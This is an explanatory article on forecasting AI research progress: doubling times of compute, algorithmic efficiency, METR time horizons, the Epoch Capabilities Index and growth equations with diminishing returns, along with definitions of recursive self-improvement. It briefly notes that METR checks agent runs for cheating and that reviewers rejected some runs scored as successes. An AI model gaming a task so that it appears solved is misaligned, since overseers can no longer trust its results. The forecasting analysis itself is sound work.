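# Projecting the pace of AI research before recursive self-improvement: doubling times with and without diminishing returns

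## What a projection of AI research progress contains

A projection of AI research progress is an estimate of how fast AI systems will improve over the coming months or years. The simplest kind assumes that a measure that has doubled at regular intervals will keep doing so. Economists who study research instead ask how much effort past improvements took, how much more the next ones will need, and whether anyone will supply it. The two methods can produce very different projections from the same data. The choice between them matters most when, as now, AI systems do much of the work at the companies that build them, but people, chips and money still limit the speed of progress.

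### Where improvement comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs to progress: computing power, algorithms and data.

Computing power is the easiest to count. Training compute (T) is the number of computing operations a developer spends on training a model, or adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. For the leading language models, T has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Better algorithms and better data both let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Better data can be cleaner text or text that another model wrote for training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for much of what people usually call algorithmic progress.

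Better algorithms and better data both reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so one quantity can cover them. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of that compute; if A doubles, half the compute suffices. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a simple way to measure A, based on the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on this measure A grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

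Multiplying the two gives effective compute, A × T. GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations to train and GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵, roughly 10,000 times as many. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines those estimates with an assumed threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year for four years, which multiplies the increase by about 80. Effective compute therefore grew about 800,000-fold, meaning that a developer using 2019 methods would have needed about 800,000 times GPT-2's compute to match GPT-4. Compute contributed about four factors of ten and algorithms just under two, which fits the finding in Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms had mattered less than compute scaling over the previous decade.

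The multiplication is a simplification, because it treats A as the same for a small model and a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function of scale. In its experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If some methods help mainly at large scale, then part of the measured growth in A came from growth in T, and that part would slow if T stopped growing.

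### What goes into research

Developers can buy chips and data, but they have to find better methods through research. For example, a researcher might change the order in which a small model sees its training text, compare the result with the old method, and apply the change to a larger model if the gain holds up. Research effort (R) is the combined input to this work from people, the computing power for their experiments, and AI systems doing research tasks.

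Experiment compute (E) made up about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The final training runs of released models used the other 10 per cent or so.

Fortune (2026) described a small example of AI assistance in research. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a system called "autoresearch" in which an AI agent looks for ways to train a small language model faster. Twenty of the agent's changes, applied together to a somewhat larger model, sped up training by 11 per cent. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the same system overnight on a model of his own and reported 37 experiments and a 19 per cent gain in performance. Gains of this size on a small model may not carry over to a frontier one, but the division of labour is typical. A person set the target, and the agent proposed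 and tested the changes, both of which required chips.

### Doubling times and straight lines

Anything that grows by the same factor every year doubles at a fixed interval, its doubling time. If the yearly factor is g, the doubling time in years is

ln 2 / ln g.

For training compute g is 5, which gives 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

On an ordinary chart, this kind of growth looks flat for years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten, so every doubling takes up the same height and steady doubling appears as a straight line. The slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Fivefold annual growth has a slope of 0.7 and a doubling is a rise of 0.3, so the doubling time is 0.3 / 0.7, or again 0.43 years. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is getting shorter. Anthropic's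 *When AI builds itself* reports such a bend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, where the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four.

Logarithms also turn the product A × T into a sum, so the slopes of log A and log T add. If T grows fivefold a year and A threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold and doubles about every 3.1 months. The growth of A is less certain than that of T. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year for all stages of training together, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Across that range, the doubling time of effective compute varies from 1.5 to 3.6 months, even with the growth of T taken as known.

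### Why improvements get harder to find

Research has diminishing returns when each further improvement takes more effort than the last. One case from AI shows the mechanism well.

Text collected from the web contains many repeats. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found a single 61-word sentence that occurred 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of 360 million web documents. A model gains almost nothing from training on a sentence for the sixty-thousandth time, but the developer still pays for the compute. Removing the repeats shrank the study's datasets by up to 19 per cent, and models trained on the cleaned text needed fewer steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

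The builders of C4 had already removed identical paragraphs, a simple job. The duplicates they left were subtler, such as advertisements that differed only in the name of a city. Lee and colleagues had to build two search tools to catch them, one for long identical passages and one for near-identical documents. The second cleaning therefore took more ingenuity than the first, and nobody can get the same gain from the same text again, so the next gain of that size has to come from somewhere else.

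In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses this to illustrate that each idea can be found only once and that AI research has used up some of its easiest gains. His other example is the balance between model size and the amount of training text, which developers got wrong for years before correcting it. Some gains are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level programs that run on the chips are 50 per cent efficient, engineers can at most double their speed.

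One discovery can also lead to several more, which pushes in the other direction. The diminishing returns exponent (β) measures the net effect, which is how fast improvements get harder to find as A rises. A β of zero means no diminishing returns. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, improvements have become harder to find on balance, so steady growth has taken ever more research effort. Karpathy expects plenty of easy gains to remain in AI, spread over training data, hardware and algorithms, with no single source dominating. Even so, β could still be positive, because many gains can remain while getting harder to find each year.

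### Three uses of "recursive self-improvement"

Better AI can help with the search for better AI, and this feedback might outpace the growing difficulty of the search. This prospect is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the phrase for quite different things. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) begins a survey of these uses with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines. Cunningham finds the phrase itself in a 2007 text by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

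The loosest use of "recursive self-improvement" counts any feedback. Karpathy told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that "we've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time", and his examples included compilers, search engines and code editors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research. A research note from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also lists Elon Musk and the web forum LessWrong as using the term this loosely. The LessWrong case is doubtful because LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* requires a system to improve its own ability to make improvements, and excludes plain self-improvement.

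Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" much more strictly, to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The company wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Its co-founder Jack Clark (2026) uses both senses in *Import AI 460*. His "maximalist" version is the autonomous successor, which he gives a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028. His "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up of the labs' own work, which he says has started at Anthropic. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening, because they define it differently.

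Other writers define recursive self-improvement by how strong the feedback is. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and no friction slows the process, though he expects that friction will. Cunningham and colleagues drop the contested phrase from their model and instead define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that speeds up even when people, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

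From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means the stage at which the acceleration sustains itself in that sense. Full automation would be a poor boundary for a forecast, because either automation or acceleration can happen without the other. A lab could automate all its research and still slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than its AI researchers improved. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over all the research tasks, yet progress can accelerate without limit if the human share shrinks fast enough and the AI systems become efficient enough.

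### The period before that point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has not reached the point where the acceleration of research sustains itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. To reach that point, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent, but reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents came into use. Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as rough and the return as rising. Tadepalli simulated where recent trends lead in the long run and got a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of his runs.

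Before recursive self-improvement, AI progress keeps accelerating only if labs continue to hire more people and build more data centres, because AI's own contribution is not enough to sustain the acceleration. A forecaster therefore has to estimate future budgets, chip supply and hiring. Once recursive self-improvement began, those inputs would still affect the speed of progress, but progress could keep accelerating even if they stopped growing.

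AI help in this period is also large but partial. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent put their output at about four times what it would have been without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People still chose most of the goals and decided which results to trust. Faster coding shortens a project only until something else holds it up, such as an experiment that is still running or a decision about what to try next. Extending an old trend line counts AI help only where it has already changed the trend, while a model of fully automated research greatly overstates it.

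A steady doubling time is compatible with both no diminishing returns and steep ones, so the past record is a weaker guide than it looks. Two hypothetical labs each triple their algorithmic efficiency every year for five years. The first has 100 researchers throughout, and every tripling takes them the same amount of work. The second starts with 100 researchers and multiplies its staff by 2.5 each year, because every tripling takes 2.5 times as much work as the one before. On a logarithmic chart of efficiency, the two labs' lines are identical. If both labs then stop hiring, the first triples its efficiency again in the following year. The second needs two and a half years for its next tripling and more than six for the one after that, even if none of its researchers duplicate each other's work.

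Real labs have grown as in the second story. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of staff at frontier labs at two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the growth in AI chips at about 3.3-fold. That makes the first story hard to believe in its pure form, but it does not establish the steepness, because the past doublings may not have required all of the added effort. Headcounts include people who do no research, new researchers partly repeat what others are doing, and many of the chips serve customers.

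## Choose a measure of progress and fit its doubling time

The two hypothetical labs had one agreed measure of efficiency, but real forecasters have to choose a measure before they can fit a doubling time. Most use the time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or algorithmic efficiency (A). The time horizon gets the most attention because its unit, human working time, is easy to picture.

### How METR measures a time horizon

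METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, and AI agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed.

The first step is to time people on a range of tasks. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks. One set has 66 small steps from a programmer's day, each taking between 1 and 30 seconds. The longest 14 of the original 170 tasks take eight hours or more. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times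 for successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.

Next, an AI agent attempts every task six times. Software scores the runs, and staff check suspicious ones for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here H is the time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, quotes METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These give a k of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would have a 36 per cent chance of success on a task twice as long as its horizon.

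The 50 per cent success rate is an average over quite different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The last step is a regression across models. METR takes the models that led the field when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date:

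log₂ H = a + b × date

With dates in years, b is the number of doublings per year and 1/b is the doubling time. The March 2025 paper also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, but both fitted much worse than the exponential. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has not slowed yet, so small changes in the data would put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

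### From seven months to 3.6

The March 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The fit on the original tasks gives 196 days, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161).

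Most of that change came from the tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent. Lower horizons for old models and higher ones for recent models make the trend line steeper, even though no model has changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall. After METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, the estimate was 129 days (104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

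On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), or tenfold growth a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes another change to the task set, which now includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Because 110 days is within January's interval for models since 2023, the November figure alone is weak evidence that progress sped up during 2026. The difference from the original seven-month estimate is much harder to attribute to chance.

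### One extrapolation, three starting dates

If the horizon is H₀ today and the doubling time is D, then after a time t it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(t / D).

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours, on Time Horizon 1.1. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it doubles 2.8 times a year, so the best model of November 2026 should reach about 37 hours. By November 2027, the best model should reach about 255 hours, or more than six 40-hour weeks.

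METR published fits with three starting years, and the choice among them changes the answer a great deal:

| First models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Projected horizon, November 2026 | Projected horizon, November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
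| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

(The projections use the doubling times from Time Horizon 1.1. For the models before 2023, METR kept its older estimates.)

The projections differ by a factor of five after one year and 23 after two. The confidence intervals do not account for this difference, because METR computes them by resampling tasks and runs while keeping the starting date fixed. The 89-day estimate is outside the interval for the fit that starts a year earlier.

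An error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time, whose effect grows the longer the projection runs. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon was wide, from 170 to 729 minutes, but at 131 days per doubling, that uncertainty moves every later date by only four or five months.

An early starting date averages out the noise of individual models, but it requires assuming that GPT-2 and a modern coding agent belong to the same trend. A later one reveals real changes sooner, but leaves very few points to fit. Time Horizon 1.1 covered 14 models, of which 11 led the field at release. Starting the fit where the chart seems to bend makes almost any bend look more certain than it is. For a projection of a year or so, the fit from 2023 is a reasonable middle choice if the forecaster shows the other two next to it. The 27 hours that METR measured in November 2026 fall between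 the first two rows, although METR used different tasks.

### Errors at the long end

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is longer than most of the tasks, so the estimate depends on a handful of them. METR therefore marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable for this set. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

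Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, ran into this problem early in 2026. In January she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her prediction much too conservative. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with a wide range of trends. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though the same caveat about the tasks applies.

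Errors in the human times mostly affect the level of the horizon rather than its growth rate. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

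The trend may also include a gain that developers can make only once. Since about 2024 they have moved a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. This works especially well for coding, which is most of what METR tests. Suppose a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1 per cent of its compute to 50 per cent over two years. That shift multiplies the compute used for reinforcement learning by 50, on top of any growth in total compute, but afterwards the share can at most double. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, expected growth to fall back in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. Growth had been about threefold a year before 2024.

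OpenAI's data fit the first half of that story. The company has published how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that this barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them must therefore have come from later stages such as reinforcement learning. But the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's estimate was still tenfold a year, possibly because the first stage of training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

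### Benchmark hours and working hours

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the results close to meaningless, and that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. METR accepts much of the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. In the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

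Benchmark results can now be compared with some data on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The task length at which agents succeeded half the time was therefore around two hours in October, less than a tenth of the benchmark figure.

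The growth rate looks more familiar. If success falls with task length along a curve like METR's, OpenAI's numbers imply 1.5 to 2.3 doublings in those seven months, or one every three to five months. This is a crude calculation from two bands of task length, and staff may have given the agents different work as the agents improved.

Progress looks worse when agents are held to a higher standard of reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. It also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Both findings can be true, because agents may have got much better at attempting long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Anyone who extrapolates a horizon should therefore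 state the success rate, and should not convert benchmark hours directly into hours of research labour.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks wear out. A test that separated the best models in 2023 may give all of them 95 per cent now. Epoch AI built the ECI to join many such tests into one long scale, with a statistical method from educational testing. Each model m gets a capability C, each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

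score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C_m − D_b))).

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as scores from other models link their tests.

The curve also corrects for crowding near the top. With α set to 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50 per cent. One more unit of capability takes it to 73 per cent, the next to 88 and the next to 95. The gains in the raw score shrink, but the index counts each step as the same size. (Published ECI scores use a different unit, which is only a convention.)

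Forecasters quote ECI growth in points per year, because doubling an ECI score has no useful meaning. Epoch AI finds 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points one every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's 3.6 months, but this is only modest support, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

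The ECI combines many tests, so a few bad tasks affect it less than they affect the time horizon. But it shares METR's bias towards tidy problems, since most benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Developers can also raise it by training for the tests. Its points have no meaning on their own, so predicting what a model ten points higher will do requires going back to the benchmarks or using a conversion like the one above.

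Forecasters also have to decide which models to include. A developer may have a model for months before the public does. If a chart dates older models by their release but also includes the newest internal ones, the recent points appear earlier than they would have under the old rule, and the line bends upward. This choice affects METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart in several ways and finds that a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. So the choice of models changes the estimate but does not seem to remove the acceleration. It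 is safest to fit public and internal models separately, each with a consistent rule for dates.

### Algorithmic efficiency

To measure A, a researcher fixes a target, such as a certain accuracy at predicting text, and compares the training compute that an old and a new method need to reach it. Matching GPT-2 took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, which means A doubled roughly every nine months.

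Of the three measures, A is the closest to what AI research produces, so the equations for diminishing returns use it. Doubling A also has a clear meaning at any level, because it halves the compute needed for the same result.

It is the hardest to observe, though. Leading developers do not publish their methods, so outsiders have to infer A from final models or measure it on small public ones, where the gains can differ from those at large scale. The estimate also depends on which capability is measured, and one based only on text prediction would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If no amount of compute would let the old method do what a new one does, the ratio is undefined. These problems help explain why Epoch AI's range for the yearly growth of A is so wide, with ends that correspond to doubling times of a year and about two months.

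Forecasters predicting what AI will be able to do should start from the time horizon and check any apparent change in speed against the ECI. To estimate how much research effort the next gain will take, they need A, even though the data for it are poor.

### Does "exponential" mean anything here?

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that any of these charts can show how fast AI is improving. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a scale that measures capability in equal units. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to succeeding 1 per cent of the time may matter more than every later gain. He argues that scores can rank models but not measure how far apart they are. Without those distances, it makes no sense to ask whether capability is growing exponentially, speeding up or stalling.

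Suppose four successive models have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Their progress is exponential when measured in hours but linear when measured in doublings. Both scales put the models in the same order, and nothing in the data shows which scale measures "capability".

There is also direct evidence that the steps on METR's scale are unequal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

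This could explain some of the faster growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes about nine months later. Most of that 12-fold gain was across the easy stretch. Over the next nine months, up to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew only 5.3-fold, so the doubling time rose from under three months to almost four. Two pairs of models are weak evidence, but they are a good reason to distrust the 89-day fit, which gives the easy stretch a lot of weight.

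The length of the tasks in METR's set that models can complete, measured by how long they take humans, has doubled at a fairly regular rate. This is a narrower finding than "AI is improving exponentially", but it is still useful. At 3.6 months per doubling, models should reach 100 hours around the middle of 2027, and that forecast can be tested whatever one thinks about units. But the only reason to expect the doubling rate to stay steady is that it has been fairly steady so far, since nothing about the scale requires it. And because "harder" depends on the scale, anyone claiming that progress is getting harder has to specify the measure.

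### Why the line might bend upward

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to double faster and faster, even if the pace of research doesn't change. They argue that long tasks need a limited set of general skills, such as planning, keeping track of what has been done, and noticing and fixing mistakes. Moving from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks may require big improvements in all of these, while a model that can already manage a one-year project may need very little more skill to manage a two-year one. If a model could correct its mistakes as fast as it made them, its horizon would have no limit. The horizon would then reach infinity at a finite level of skill, so each doubling would have to take less additional skill as the model approached that level. AI is also speeding up the research itself, which is a separate reason to expect faster doublings.

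If the horizon starts at 27 hours, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, then all the doublings together take 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, after which the horizon is infinite. After one year the horizon is about 390 hours, compared with 270 if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. After two years it is about 37,000 hours, compared with 2,700. Because the intervals are so wide, a year of data would hardly be enough to distinguish the two cases.

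The record so far is mixed. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a steepening curve that put the 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours by the end of that year. In August, GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes. A commenter in the thread tdo started took this as strong evidence against the curve and did not expect any model to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by the end of the year. No model did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve projected.

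## Project forward with and without diminishing returns

Extending a fitted doubling time assumes that growth will continue at the same rate. Economists instead use an equation that relates the speed of progress to research effort (R) and to the progress researchers have already made. The two methods agree as long as effort keeps growing at its old rate, but their projections soon diverge when effort growth slows. In the example below, extending the doubling time gives a 243-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency (A) over five years, while the equation gives a 19-fold gain.

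### The law of motion

The equation is

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, in units of A per year. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

g_A = θ · R^λ / A^β

Here g_A is a continuous growth rate, so a yearly tripling is ln 3, or 1.10. The other symbols are:

- R, research effort, with all its inputs combined into a single index.
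- λ, the parallel-effort exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only 41 per cent, because people working at the same time partly repeat each other's work.
- β, the diminishing returns exponent. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given effort can achieve. If β is 0, the level of A makes no difference.
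- θ, a constant that matches the equation to today's speed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that θ changes how fast A grows but not what kind of growth it is. The kind depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the return to research.

The equation comes from Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Growth models of the time predicted that a larger research workforce would make growth permanently faster, which did not fit the records of industrialised economies. To fix this, Jones kept research as the source of growth, but in his model the long-run growth rate depends on outside factors such as population growth. According to Jones (2004), *Growth and Ideas*, models that Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus published in the 1960s had already produced this result, which Nordhaus called a "peculiar result".

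The exponent on A in the first equation is 1−β, so past progress reduces the number of units a researcher adds only if β exceeds one. Jones describes two opposite effects. Earlier discoveries can make researchers more productive, which he calls standing on shoulders, or they can make new ones harder to find, as each catch does in a pond with 100 fish. With β between zero and one, the first effect is stronger when progress is counted in units of A. The same team adds more units every year but a smaller percentage, because A grows proportionally faster than the number of units added. With β above one, the number of units added each year also falls. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β for the whole US economy above one.

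### One lab, two explanations

Suppose a lab has tripled both A and R every year, and set both to 1 today. Cunningham and colleagues use the same round numbers to calibrate their model. They imply that r is 1, but they fit many pairs of λ and β, of which two are enough to show the range:

- In the steep case, λ and β are both 1. Every tripling of A makes further percentage gains three times as hard to find, and tripling the effort makes up for it exactly.
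- In the gentle case, λ and β are both 0.5. Every tripling of A makes further gains only 1.7 times as hard to find (the square root of three). But the added researchers duplicate so much that tripling the effort speeds up discovery by only the same factor of 1.7.

In both cases, past progress is a threefold gain every year, which is a doubling time of 7.6 months, and θ is ln 3.

Projecting them forward requires solving the equation. Multiplying both sides by β · A^(β−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of A^β and removes A from the right side. Adding up over time then gives the solution that Tadepalli also uses:

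A^β = A₀^β + βθ ∫ R^λ dt

A₀ is the starting value of A, and the integral is the total research done since then, discounted for duplication. A forecaster can calculate A for any date by putting a projection of R, from a hiring plan or a chip forecast, into the integral.

### If effort stops growing

The harshest test is to freeze R at today's level. The integral is then just the elapsed time t in years, and

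A = (1 + βθt)^(1/β).

In the steep case this is 1 + 1.10t, a straight line that reaches 6.5 after five years. In the gentle case it is (1 + 0.55t)², which reaches 14. Both are among the cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), which sorts growth paths by the power of A in the equation. A power of zero gives linear growth, and a power of one half gives quadratic growth. Ord points out that when β is positive and the research population is constant, Jones's equation does not produce even exponential growth.

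The lengthening of the doubling times follows a simple rule. Going from A to 2A raises A^β by (2^β − 1) · A^β, so it takes

(2^β − 1) · A^β / (βθR^λ)

years. For the next doubling, A is twice as large, which multiplies the whole expression by 2^β. With effort frozen, then, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. In the steep case the first three doublings take 11, 22 and 44 months. In the gentle case they take 9, 13 and 18 months.

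By the same rule, each tripling takes 3^β times as much work as the last. In the earlier hypothetical lab that factor was 2.5, so β was 0.83.

### If effort keeps growing

Taking logarithms of the growth-rate equation and differentiating gives the condition for a steady pace, in the form that Cunningham and colleagues use:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · g_R − β · g_A

The first term on the right is the push from growing effort, where g_R is the growth rate of R. The second is the drag from ideas getting harder to find, and it is stronger when A grows faster. If A grows too fast for the effort behind it, the drag wins and growth slows. If A grows too slowly, the push wins and growth speeds up. The two balance when

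g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R.

So the doubling time settles at a constant value even though each doubling takes more research effort than the last. Chips are the standard example. Jones reports that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, while the research effort needed for each doubling rose to 18 times its level in the early 1970s.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains r in words as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. This is exact if effort grows steadily or if λ is 1. It fails in the gentle case with frozen effort, where r is 1 but doubling cumulative research eventually doubles A twice. With frozen effort, cumulative research doubles when the same team works for twice as long. This does not increase the rate of duplication, so the number of doublings depends on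 β and not on λ.

No lab can triple its research effort every year forever, so a more realistic slowdown is a drop in effort growth from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. Because r is 1, A must eventually grow 1.5-fold a year as well, which means a doubling time of 20.5 months instead of 7.6. Getting there takes a while. The solution for this path is

A^β = 1 + (ln 3 / ln 1.5) · (1.5^(λt) − 1)

and after five years it gives 19 in the steep case and 33 in the gentle one.

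| Research effort from today | Gain after five years, steep case | Gain after five years, gentle case | Years to a 100-fold gain, steep case | Years to a 100-fold gain, gentle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 243 | 243 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Grows 1.5-fold a year | 19 | 33 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Stays at today's level | 6.5 | 14 | 90 | 16 |

Someone who extends the old doubling time gets the first row whatever happens to effort.

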